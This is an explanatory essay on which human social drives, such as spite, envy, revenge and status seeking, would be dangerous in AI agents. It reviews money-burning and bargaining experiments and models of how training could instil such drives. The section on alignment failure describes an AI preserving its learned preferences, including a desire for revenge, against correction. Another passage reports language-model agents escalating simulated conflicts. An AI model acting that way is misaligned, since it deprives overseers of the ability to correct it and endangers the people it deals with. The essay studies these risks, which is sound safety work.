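# Which human social drives would be dangerous to reproduce in AI agents

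## What is a social drive, and how could an AI agent acquire one?

A social drive is a motive that values something about other people for its own sake, such as their welfare, opinion, rank or group. Such motives can lead people to help strangers, share money and keep promises, but also to destroy a rival's gains, take revenge, chase admiration or favour their own side. Behavioural economists study them with simple games played for real money, and researchers now put language-model agents through the same games. These agents are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that choose actions as well as answering questions. They learn from human writing and human judgements, so they may pick up human motives along with human skills, including some motives that would be dangerous in an AI agent.

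A person's choice can show that they care about more than their own gain without showing what their motive is. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) gave 491 people in the UK 40 tokens each and let them spend tokens to destroy the bonuses of strangers who had earlier counted emojis for money. Each token spent destroyed 5 of the stranger's and brought the participant nothing in return, so someone who cared only about their own earnings would have spent none. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of strangers who had relied entirely on a language model for their answers.

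### Four motives for the same act

Spite is valuing another's loss for its own sake. A spiteful player will give something up to make another player lose, even when it is not behind and has suffered no wrong. Envy is disliking being worse off than another enough to give something up to reduce the other's lead, so an envious player does this only when behind.

Revenge is wanting someone to be harmed because they did harm, whether or not this deters anything. Deterrence is punishing someone, or threatening to, only because it changes future behaviour. Suppose a player in a game can give up a point to harm another player. A vengeful player does this only after the other player has done harm, and does it even if that player will never find out. A player who only wants to deter keeps the point whenever giving it up wouldn't change later behaviour.

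| Situation | Spiteful player | Envious player | Vengeful player | Player who only deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, unharmed, no later meeting | Pays | Keeps the point | Keeps the point | Keeps the point |
| Behind, unharmed, no later meeting | Pays | Pays | Keeps the point | Keeps the point |
| Ahead, harmed earlier, offender will never learn of the payment | Pays | Keeps the point | Pays | Keeps the point |
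| Ahead, harmed earlier, offender will learn of it and play again | Pays | Keeps the point | Pays | Pays, if it will change the offender's behaviour |

People mix these motives, and whether someone is "behind" depends on what they compare. In the emoji experiment, the burners were ahead in total pay, receiving at least £2.25 while the strangers received at most £2.00, but behind in bonuses, with 40 tokens against 100. Niszczota and Grützner designed the task so that the main reason to burn the stranger's money would be that the stranger had not earned it, which is a separate motive.

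Some experiments vary the situation to sort people by motive. In *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) let 300 students burn half of a partner's 60 Czech crowns at no cost to themselves. The students decided separately for a partner who had chosen to burn, a partner who had not, and a richer partner who could do nothing. Only 1.7% burned every time, the pattern expected from spite. Another 6% burned when the partner had burned and when the partner was richer and inactive, as people who dislike inequality would. The largest burning group, 45%, burned only when the partner had burned. Because burning was free, the experiment picked up weak motives as well as strong ones. Its measure of spite also included a wish to finish ahead.

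To distinguish revenge from deterrence, an experimenter has to control what the offender learns. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) reports an experiment in which players entrusted money to a trustee, who could return half, a quarter or nothing. One player could then pay to cut the trustee's payoff. The trustee received a message if the punishment was open. If it was hidden, he received no message and could not infer the punishment from his final payoff, so it could not teach him anything. In a control condition, a computer chose the amount to return, which left only motives such as spite and envy for punishing. Players paid even for hidden punishment, and they paid more when the trustee had chosen to return nothing than when the computer had.

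Fear complicates the test for spite because people may attack to avoid being attacked. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of experiments on destruction, describes a one-round game in which about half of the participants attacked when both players could, compared with 4% when only one player could. A clean test for spite therefore has to remove the other player's ability to attack.

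### For its own sake, or as a means

In practice, we can tell a drive from a means by removing the further goal and seeing whether the behaviour continues. Suppose an agent sabotages a competitor when a prize goes to the top scorer. If it stops once the prize is removed, the sabotage was a means to winning the prize. If it continues, the agent values either the competitor's loss or the lead itself.

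A drive can arise because it produces a useful result, yet not aim at that result. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, argue that human revenge evolved because it discouraged others from exploiting the avenger, and they define revenge by that function. The function explains why the desire exists, but an avenger can want the offender to suffer without thinking about the future. Similarly, training might reward an AI agent for punishing others because punishment deters, and produce an agent that values punishment for its own sake.

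For motives that concern only who ends up with how much, economists have a compact notation. A utility function is a formula for how much a person values an outcome, and a selfish person's utility depends on their own payoff alone. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, give a simple two-player version that adds the other's payoff:

- When behind: utility = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff
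- When ahead or level: utility = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff

Both weights lie between −1 and 1. The player is selfish if both are zero, altruistic if both are positive, and spiteful if both are negative. A negative α with a positive β gives inequality aversion, which combines envy when behind with generosity when ahead.

The formula also sets a threshold for the opening choice. For a player who is behind, giving up 1 point lowers utility by (1 − α), and destroying 5 of the other player's points changes it by −5α. The total change is −1 − 4α, which is positive only if α is below −1/4. For a player who is ahead, β has to be below −1/4. A player with milder envy or spite would not destroy the points, so this choice would not reveal it. The formula does not cover revenge or deterrence, because they depend on who did what and on what happens next.

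Researchers do not agree on how to use the words "envy" and "spite". Fehr and Charness label the player with two negative weights "envious/spiteful", as if the words were interchangeable. Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, objects to a model by Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson that lets people who are better off feel envy, arguing that envy requires a person to feel inferior. The distinction matters in practice for AI because an envious agent would leave alone anyone who has less than it does, and a spiteful one would not.

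The last two drives on the list are status seeking and in-group favouritism. Status seeking is valuing rank, admiration or deference for its own sake. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015), a review of the psychological literature, defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, and distinguishes it from power and financial success. So a person who wants admiration only for the salary it brings is not seeking status in this sense. In-group favouritism is treating members of one's own group better than others because of their membership. The way to detect it is to change only the group label.

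Prosociality is the willingness to give something up to benefit others or follow shared norms. It can come from a drive, such as concern for another's welfare, or from a calculation about reputation. To separate the two, many experimenters have strangers play a game once and anonymously, so that they have no reputation to protect.

### The games

Five games supply most of the evidence.

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing.
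- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to destroy the proposer's 8, perhaps from envy and perhaps in revenge for the insult.
- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. With one set of payoffs from *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), mutual cooperation earns each player 65 and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the cooperator with 10. Defection pays more in any single round, but the other player can answer it in the next.
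- In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how many tokens to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. If four players share a pot that grows by 60%, a token put in returns 0.4 to each of them, so the group gains and the contributor loses. The version with punishment adds a second stage, which *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) carries over to language models: players see the contributions and may pay to sanction one another.
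- In the money-burning game, which Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, ran in its original form, players give up some of their own cash to destroy other players' cash. A close relative, the joy-of-destruction game, starts both players with equal amounts, to take away the grounds for envy. In its "hidden" version chance may also destroy the money, so the victim cannot be sure whom to blame.

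Players in the public goods game can sanction another player by paying to reduce that player's payoff. The sanction is called costly punishment if the target broke a norm, usually by contributing little, and antisocial punishment if the target contributed as much as the punisher or more.

### How a drive could enter an AI system

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of human text. They then train it on examples of good answers and on human ratings, and often use reinforcement learning to reward success at tasks. Any of these stages could give the model a drive that nobody intended.

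Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, describe four ways in which training could select for spite: as an inferred preference, as a proxy for reward, as a commitment device and through a failure of generalisation. They define "spite" broadly as any intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences under at least some conditions, including revenge and hatred of particular groups. They worry mainly that such motives make ruinous conflict more likely. Their argument is based on evolutionary game theory and reasoning about what training rewards, and they give no example of a trained system that became spiteful.

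Imitation is the most direct way for an AI agent to acquire a social drive. Human text is full of feuds, boasts and partisanship, and a model that predicts it well must be able to reproduce them. Macé and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learns from the demonstrations of a person who often retaliates even when it brings no benefit. A spiteful objective fits those demonstrations, so training may select it as the person's preference. Still, a model can write a vengeful character without valuing revenge. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) induces social preferences in a model through persona prompts, which tell it what character to adopt. A motive that depends on such a prompt may belong only to the character.

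When a language model is trained on human approval, raters compare its answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. If raters favour answers that humiliate an opponent or flatter their own political side, the model learns to give such answers. The model could also come to value approval for its own sake. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, an essay about a hypothetical AI that works like a human brain, warns that rewarding such a system for a person's approval could give it an ordinary status drive and make it willing to lie for praise. It argues that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because the other person's immediate reaction depends on the impression the agent makes. Nobody has built an AI of that kind, but raters' approval plays a comparable part in training language models.

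Competition with other agents can directly reward harm. Suppose two agents hold 10 points each, and one gives up 1 point to destroy 5 of the other's. It now leads 9 to 5. This helps the agent if developers keep whichever one finishes first, but not if they select on absolute scores, because it has lost a point. Under the first rule, harming others is a reliable proxy for reward, so an agent could come to value the harm itself. Macé and colleagues expect a similar pressure towards hostility to outsiders when groups of agents compete for scarce resources.

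Competition can also favour spite as a commitment device. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who would rather crash than give way has an advantage if the other driver knows it, because the other will then swerve. Training that rewards such victories could select for a real willingness to bear losses to hurt an opponent. But in the evolutionary models that Macé and colleagues draw on, selection does not favour such preferences when other players cannot observe them.

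A failure of generalisation needs less pressure than any of these. Agents might learn to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment for a single defection. If every agent cooperates during training, none carries out the threat, so training never corrects its severity. After release, the first defection or misunderstanding could then set off far more punishment than deterrence requires. Macé and colleagues suggest that disproportionate human vengeance may have a similar explanation.

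Finally, developers can install a motive on purpose. They can fine-tune a model on examples of the choices they want, as *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* does, or write a reward function that rewards an agent for improving people's welfare, as proposals for humanlike social drives suggest. But the agent may not acquire the motive the developer intended. For example, a developer might try to make an agent kind by rewarding it whenever people look pleased, but the agent would get the same reward for deceiving those people as for helping them.

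## When would a social drive make an AI agent dangerous?

A drive that does limited damage in a person could do much more in an AI agent, which may be more powerful than those it deals with and may run as thousands of copies. Four questions help to judge how dangerous each drive would be:

- Does an agent with this drive value others' losses?
- Does the drive make costly conflict more likely?
- Does its harmlessness depend on checks that hold among people but may not hold for AI, such as similar power, fear of being caught, mortality and slow action?
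- Does the harm spread when developers copy the agent many times?

An agent that values others' losses has a reason to cause them even when there is nothing to fight over. Macé and colleagues therefore treat deliberate harm as a separate danger from conflict. Spite, envy and revenge all give an agent this reason in at least some situations. Status seeking is harder to classify because a status seeker may not care whether others suffer, but can often rise in rank only if another agent falls.

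### How spite makes fights more likely

If a fight destroys part of what two sides want, some way of dividing the whole would leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from this point to ask why rational states go to war. He makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Spite works in a similar way, because a spiteful agent values the damage itself.

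Suppose two agents have to divide 100. A fight destroys 40 and gives each an even chance of taking the remaining 60, so each can expect 30. Each agent values its own payoff minus s times the other's, where s measures its spite. Fighting is then worth 30 − 30s to each of them, and a share of x is worth x − s(100 − x). An agent accepts the share if

x − s(100 − x) ≥ 30 − 30s

The smallest share it accepts is therefore (30 + 70s)/(1 + s). The other agent has the same minimum, so the range of deals both accept has width 40(1 − s)/(1 + s).

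| Spite (s) | Smallest share each accepts | Width of the range | How sure of winning both can be and still reach a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 13.3 | 61% |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Once s, the weight an agent puts on another's losses relative to its own, passes 0.2, the agent is willing to give up 1 point to destroy 5 of the other's. At that point, the range of deals both agents prefer to a fight has shrunk by a third. At s = 1 their interests are exactly opposed, and each prefers a deal to a fight only if it gets more than half, so no deal satisfies both.

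If the agents knew each other's strength, they could reach a deal even when the range of acceptable deals was narrow, because both would prefer any deal in that range to fighting. When they are unsure, both may expect to win and demand too much for a deal to be possible. An agent that puts its chance of winning at p demands at least 60p + 40s/(1 + s). Without spite, the agents can still reach a deal when each is 80% sure that it would win. With spite at s = 0.5, no deal is possible once both are more than 61% sure. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents would disagree like this only if each had information that the other lacked.

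A fight can also start because one side gambles that the other is weak. Suppose one agent makes a single offer, and the other either accepts it or fights. The proposer knows only that its opponent's chance of winning is either 30% or 70%, with both equally likely. Without spite, a weak opponent accepts as little as 18 and a strong one as little as 42. If the proposer offers 42, it keeps 58 for certain. If it offers 18, it keeps 82 when the opponent is weak and can expect 18 from a fight when the opponent is strong, an average of 50. It therefore offers 42, and there is no fight.

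If both agents have s = 0.5, the opponent demands about 31 when weak and 55 when strong. The safe offer is now 55, which would leave the proposer with 45. Because the proposer dislikes the opponent's gains, it prefers to offer 31 and risk a fight, which happens half the time. In this example, the proposer starts to gamble once s exceeds 0.25.

Fearon points out that a weak opponent gains by pretending to be strong, so the proposer has little reason to believe an opponent that says it is strong. More convincing signals, such as mobilising troops, can raise the risk of war.

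Like spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Clifton lists both motives in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which is about future AI systems with very general abilities. In the extreme case, an unforgiving agent would rather punish a rival forever than accept any settlement but its preferred one. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely, but milder versions still rule out some deals.

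### Checks that may not hold for AI

People who harm others usually risk retaliation from the victim and may be punished by the authorities, so a weak motive to do harm may not affect what they do. For instance, an agent whose spite s is below 0.2 will not give up 1 point to destroy 5 of another's. But if the agent expects to lose only 0.05 points by doing the same damage, because it is powerful or is confident that nobody will trace the damage to it, the threshold falls to 0.01. Spite too weak to ever affect a person's behaviour could then be enough to make the agent act.

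Courts seem to restrain or replace private revenge. According to the blog Broadstreet, the psychologists Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton compared 192 societies and found that blood revenge was more common in those without a formal justice system. AI agents that work for different companies or countries may have no court to turn to.

Time also restrains people, because they calm down before they act and their grudges eventually die with them. An AI agent doesn't age, and it can act before a person has time to intervene. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, warns of rapid, unintended escalation if militaries give these systems a role in command. It describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language-model agents ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts, even when peaceful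 options were available. The experiment is evidence of a risk of conflict, but it can't be tied to a particular drive because the result doesn't explain why the models escalated.

AI agents also face checks that people do not. A developer can record everything an agent does, retrain it or switch it off. A drive is more dangerous the more developers must rely on those controls to keep it harmless.

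### What copying changes

Copying a model can make a rare disposition common. Only 1.7% of the students studied by Staněk and colleagues burned money in every situation, so most people seldom deal with someone like that. But if developers gave a model the same disposition, every agent running on that model could have it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that many agents will run on a small number of similar models and so share the same faults.

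Copies of a spiteful agent would also often bargain with each other, whereas most spiteful people bargain with someone who is not spiteful, because strong spite is rare. In the bargaining example, the range of acceptable deals is about 27 wide if one agent has s = 0.5 and the other has no spite, but only 13 if both have s = 0.5.

Copying multiplies good dispositions too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also reports an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which groups of agents played a cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time, while those running on Google's Gemini often cooperated less than 60% of the time. These were 2024 models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows how a difference between models can become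 a difference between whole populations.

### Would an agent without spite get worse deals?

The bargaining example also gives a reason to want some spite, because an agent can gain by being the more spiteful one. If one agent has s = 0.5 and the other has none, the spiteful agent accepts nothing below 43, while the other accepts anything from 30 upwards. The spiteful agent will therefore get between 43 and 70, and the middle of the range moves from 50 to about 57. If the other agent becomes equally spiteful, the middle returns to 50, the range narrows, and both agents lose.

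A taste for revenge can help by making threats credible. Punishing a cheat adds to the victim's loss rather than undoing it, so a purely calculating victim would often let the matter go. A cheat who knows this has little to fear. The economist Robert Frank proposed that anger solves this problem. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, anger commits people to punishing a cheat even when they would be better off letting the matter go.

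*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) tested this idea with 294 people. In one version of the game, the first player could share, which gave her $7 and the second player $13, or grab, which gave her $17 and him $3. After a grab, the second player could accept his $3 or punish, leaving both with nothing. In the experiment's model, he has the same kind of utility as in the bargaining example, except that s grows with his frustration. He punishes if s is above 3/17, or about 0.18. Making a threat leads him to expect a better offer, so a grab frustrates him more.

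In the rounds where the second player could send a message before the first player moved, first players shared 65.8% of the time after a threat and 46.4% after other messages. When first players grabbed instead, second players punished 43.1% of the time if they had made a threat and 17.7% if they had sent another message. So second players who made threats got better deals, but there was more destruction when their threats failed. Players chose whether to threaten, so those who did may already have been more willing to punish.

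Theoretical work shows the same trade-off. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) shows that "irrational" toughness wins better bargains but causes more wasteful conflict. In the model from *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004), selection leaves a population of moderately tough bargainers.

There is also some historical evidence. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compared US presidents raised in the South, which has a strong culture of honour, with other presidents. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve force and lasted twice as long on average, but they were three times as likely to end in a US victory. The comparison covers few presidents and concerns reputation more than revenge.

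### The reply, and where it is weak

Macé and colleagues accept that rivals might offer worse deals to an AI system they believe is less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because rivals would have to notice the change and respond to it. A rival might not know what shaped the system's preferences, or might already have committed to a strategy.

This reply works well when spite is hidden. An agent can't win concessions through spite that nobody can detect, so it loses no bargaining power by lacking that spite.

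Rivals may also fail to use what they know. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model negotiators understood what the other side wanted when told, but didn't reliably get better deals from it. More capable negotiators might, and the experiment concerned preferences about the terms of a deal, not spite.

The reply is weakest when rivals can tell what an agent is like. Clifton suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves and let rivals inspect the copies. Even without inspection, an agent that bargains as thousands of copies leaves a long record for rivals to study. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier findings that people can already exploit language-model negotiators by being persistent, and that the models tend to concede where a person would hold out.

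But an agent that rivals can inspect may not need spite to make its threats credible. It could commit itself to a limited punishment for a particular act. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the report by Macé and colleagues, suggests that AI systems could deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can check. The center warns, however, that two agents could commit themselves to incompatible demands.

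It is therefore also studying "safe Pareto improvements", changes to bargaining strategies that leave every side better off and can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power. The worry about worse deals applies most when rivals can tell that the agent lacks spite but the agent cannot reliably commit itself. Clifton thinks AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can make the commitments needed to avoid them.

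### If alignment fails

Macé and colleagues' second reply concerns failures of alignment, where an AI system ends up with goals its developers didn't intend. They think reducing spite would matter most in this case. An agent generally tries to preserve its preferences, because with different ones it would do less to achieve what it values now. Keeping spite out of its preferences could therefore have a lasting effect even if its other goals were wrong. A system without spite would be less likely to start ruinous fights or harm others deliberately. If it got worse deals from its rivals, people would lose little, since it wouldn't be bargaining for them anyway.

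Reducing spite doesn't help when alignment succeeds, because worse deals for the system are then worse deals for the people it represents. It also assumes that developers who failed to give a system the right goals could still keep out one bad motive, and Macé and colleagues are not confident of that. If motives formed early in training become lasting goals, developers would have to predict which motives will form and what goals they will become. If only the final training objective matters, developers would have to avoid rewarding harm to rivals, and the system would have to adopt that objective instead of merely appearing to. Overall, Macé and colleagues consider reducing spite only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". An agent's tendency to preserve its preferences also makes mistakes harder to correct, because an agent that learned to want revenge in training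 would try to keep that desire.

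## How much will people pay out of spite or envy?

In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how natural selection can spread spite, even though an animal that harms itself to harm another ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. A social behaviour spreads under his rule if r × B > C, where C is the actor's loss in fitness and B is the other animal's gain. The relatedness r measures how much more likely the other animal is to share the actor's genes than an average member of the population. Harm makes B negative, so r must also be negative, which means the victim must be less related to the actor than average.

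In a very small population almost any victim meets this condition, because selection depends on how an animal does compared with its competitors. Suppose each animal has 10 units of food, and one gives up 1 unit to destroy 5 of another's, leaving itself with 9. In a group of four, the average falls to 8.5, so the harmer is now above average. In a group of six, the average falls to 9, the same as the harmer's share. In a group of 100, the average is 9.94, so the harmer is below average.

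Few populations are that small, but animals often compete mainly with their neighbours, so the number of local competitors often matters more than the total population. But neighbours are often relatives, which works against spite. E. O. Wilson described another possibility in *Sociobiology* (1975), that harming an outsider can help the harmer's family. For example, sterile soldier larvae of the wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* kill less closely related larvae inside the same caterpillar, which leaves more food for their siblings. Biologists could equally call this altruism towards the siblings.

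These models suggest that people should be more destructive where they compete with their neighbours for scarce resources, though they don't show that human spite evolved in the same way. A field experiment in southern Namibia fits that prediction. As Jeon and Mago report, Prediger and colleagues (2014) let livestock herders pay to reduce another person's income. In areas with poor grazing, 40% did so, compared with 23% in areas with better grazing. Among herders who did not expect the other person to do the same to them, the figures were 22% and 7%. The two areas had similar cultures and politics, but the researchers could not assign people to them at random, so something other than scarcity may explain the difference.

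### Burning other people's money

In 1998, Zizzo and Oswald ran a money-burning game in which some players got an unfair advantage. The 116 participants at Warwick University, mostly students, played in groups of four and first bet tokens over ten rounds. The two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet received 130 tokens per round instead of 100, and then another 500 as a gift. This left them with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Everyone could then pay to destroy the other players' money anonymously, at a price of 2p to 25p per £1, depending on the session.

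Of these players, 62.5% burned some money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings. At a price of 25p, players burned less, about £3.15 each compared with £5.64 at lower prices, but they were about as likely to burn something. Zizzo and Oswald had expected that price to stop the burning. On average, players gave up 14.6% of their own earnings to burn other people's.

Some of this looks like envy, since players burned rich players' money more than poor players' money. But players with more money burned about as much as players with less, which envy alone wouldn't explain. The disadvantaged players also burned the gifts much more heavily than money won by betting. They seem to have cared whether the others deserved their money, as well as how much the others had.

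Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed envy as a motive with the first joy-of-destruction game. Forty students at Tilburg University rated magazine advertisements for pay. After each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost to themselves. When the partner could see what they had done, students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. When the partner could not tell whether the student or chance had destroyed the money, the figure was 39.4%. Students who had earned less did not destroy noticeably more.

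Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that people take pleasure in being nasty, but their experiment had only 20 pairs of students, and destroying money was free. Jeon and Mago describe a later one-round version by Abbink and Herrmann (2011), in which destroying money cost a fifth of the damage. In that version, 25.8% of participants destroyed money when they could hide what they had done, and 10% did when they could not. Staněk and colleagues repeated the comparison with free destruction and found no significant difference, although their sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting an effect the size of Abbink and Herrmann's. Only 8.6% destroyed money in their standard game. Given these conflicting results, the effect of hiding is uncertain.

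Destruction is common in experiments, but its rate varies widely. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People destroyed others' income in about 30% of the decisions where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum amount. According to the supplement, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, the rate was 33% in joy-of-destruction games and 22% in money-burning games. If envy were the main motive, the rate should be higher in money-burning games, because those are the ones that usually include inequality. The games differ in other ways too, but Karakostas and colleagues also found little support for the idea that people destroy more when they have less than others.

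They found no sign that journals favour studies with high rates of destruction. If anything, published studies reported less of it.

### Disliked people and undeserved money

People might pay more to harm someone they already dislike. *A behavioral measure for spite* (2026) adapts a task that psychologists use to measure how generosity declines with social distance. Participants decided repeatedly whether to give up part of a hypothetical reward so that a person they disliked would lose money. In the first experiment, more than half made at least one spiteful choice, and participants made fewer such choices as social distance increased. Larger losses for the other person did not lead to more spiteful choices in that experiment, but they did in the second, which had older participants.

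Participants who made more of these choices also scored higher on questionnaires about spitefulness and Machiavellianism, so the task probably measures something real about them. But a disliked person may have wronged them, in which case the motive could be revenge. The rewards were also imaginary, though that may matter less than it seems, because real money reduced destruction only slightly in an experiment by Masclet and Rebière (2023), cited by Jeon and Mago.

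The emoji-counting experiment by Niszczota and Grützner used real money and strangers. Its participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of strangers who had had no access to a language model. For strangers who had used one, the figure rose with each task they had used it for:

| Tasks done with a language model | Share of bonus destroyed |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 14% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% |
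| 3 of 5 | 25% |
| 4 of 5 | 30% |
| 5 of 5 | 36% |

The strangers' bonus was always £1, so spite, or a dislike of having less, could explain the 10% but not the rise to 36%. Most of the burning must have been a reaction to how the strangers had earned the money. Fear does not explain it, because the strangers could not retaliate.

The sums were small. Destroying the whole bonus cost 20p, so destroying 36% of it cost about 7p. Participants also made 13 decisions knowing that only one, chosen at random, would count. Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroy more when they must decide in advance for several possible situations, so the 36% may be somewhat high.

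### Confusion, boredom and fear

Misunderstanding the game may explain why a few players burned money, but it can't explain most of the money burned. When Zizzo and Oswald excluded the ten players who seemed not to have understood the instructions, the share who burned stayed at 62%. In about half of the sessions, they also explained aloud that nobody could gain by burning. Among players who understood the game, this reduced the share who burned from 67% to 58%, but the amount burned went up.

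People may also destroy money because the experiment gives them little else to do, or because they think the researchers want them to, and this is harder to rule out. Jeon and Mago report that Müller and colleagues (2022) reduced destruction significantly by giving players another activity alongside the game. When Müller and colleagues described the money as the group's common property, destruction fell almost to zero. Abbink and Sadrieh had their students rate advertisements partly to avoid this problem, and still saw a lot of destruction when students could hide it. Staněk and colleagues ran a full experiment on something else first, and saw little destruction. So the setting has a large effect, and a burning rate from one experiment is a poor guide to how spiteful people are in general.

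The most serious objection is that people may destroy others' money because they fear being burned first, not out of spite or envy. One of Zizzo and Oswald's players, who had received the gift and also won the most tokens, wrote, "I knew I was going to be fried by the other players," and so burned 1,000 tokens from each of them. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 56% of those who destroyed money when they could hide it expected their partner to do the same, compared with 86% of those who destroyed money when they could not hide it.

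Jeon and Mago list several one-sided experiments, which remove this fear, with mixed results. Abbink and de Haan (2014) let players pay to knock out a partner, which wiped out the partner's earnings and made retaliation impossible. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could do this and zero when only one could. Three other one-sided games had rates of 4% (the game mentioned earlier), 11% and 15.5%.

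Staněk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting the people who burned money in their standard game. Of these, 58% would burn only if their partner did, and 19% burned in every situation.

Spite seems to be real but uncommon. In experiments with no inequality, no wrong to avenge and no risk of attack, between 0% and about 15% of people destroy a stranger's money, and in some of these experiments it cost them nothing to do so.

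### Putting a number on envy

The standard way to measure envy comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. For two players, their formula is:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

The weight α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Someone with α = 0.5 who has £4 while another person has £10 is £6 behind, and feels as if they had only £1. A positive α means envy here, whereas in Fehr and Charness's version, given earlier, a negative α does. The weight β has the same meaning in both. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that neither weight is negative and that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β).

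The formula predicts which offers a responder in the ultimatum game will turn down. Suppose the proposer offers s out of 10, where s is less than 5, and keeps 10 − s. The responder would be behind by 10 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(10 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if

s − α(10 − 2s) ≥ 0, which means s ≥ 10α/(1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, the lowest offer the responder will accept is 2.5. The threshold stays below 5 however envious the responder is, because an equal split leaves nothing to envy.

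The same weight determines when a player will burn money. Suppose a player who is well behind pays 1 to destroy 5 of the other's. The player loses 1, but the gap shrinks by 4, because the other's loss of 5 is partly offset by the player's own loss. Utility changes by

−1 + 4α

which is positive if α is greater than 0.25. More generally, the most this player will pay to destroy 1 is α/(1 + α).

| α | Lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | Most a player who is behind will pay to destroy £1 |
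|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0p |
| 0.12 | 1.0 | 11p |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 20p |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 33p |
| 1 | 3.3 | 50p |
| 4 | 4.4 | 80p |

As given earlier, a player who is level or ahead will pay only if β is below −0.25, which means the player enjoys being ahead. So the formula can describe spite as well as envy, but only if we drop Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is never negative.

### Does the formula fit?

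Fehr and Schmidt chose values of α to match how people had behaved in earlier ultimatum games. They assumed that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. If so, the 70% with α above 0 should be willing to burn a richer person's money when it costs them nothing. Staněk and colleagues tested this situation with their richer, inactive partner, and no more than about 10% of students burned the partner's money.

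This is likely because people reject a low offer partly to retaliate against someone who chose to insult them. Researchers who calculate α from rejections alone count this wish to retaliate as envy. The students had nothing to retaliate against, because their richer partner had made no choice.

The formula also underpredicts how much people burned in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment. In a group of four, it averages a player's gaps with the other three. Suppose the poorest player pays 25p to burn £1 of one richer player's money. That narrows the gap with the victim by 75p but widens the gap with each of the other two by 25p. The gaps shrink by only 25p in total, or about 8p on average, so burning is worthwhile only if α is above 3. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, just 10% of people are that envious. This calculation ignores what the player expects the others to burn, but it suggests that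 resentment of the unfair gifts, or fear, caused much of the burning.

A single value of α is therefore best seen as a summary of how people behave in a particular kind of game. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. Counting the more precise estimates more heavily, they found an average of 0.467 for α, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.30 and 0.64, and 0.331 for β, with a range of 0.27 to 0.40. Estimates of α were higher in games where players respond to each other than in those where one person simply chooses between payments, as we would expect if some of the measured envy is really retaliation.

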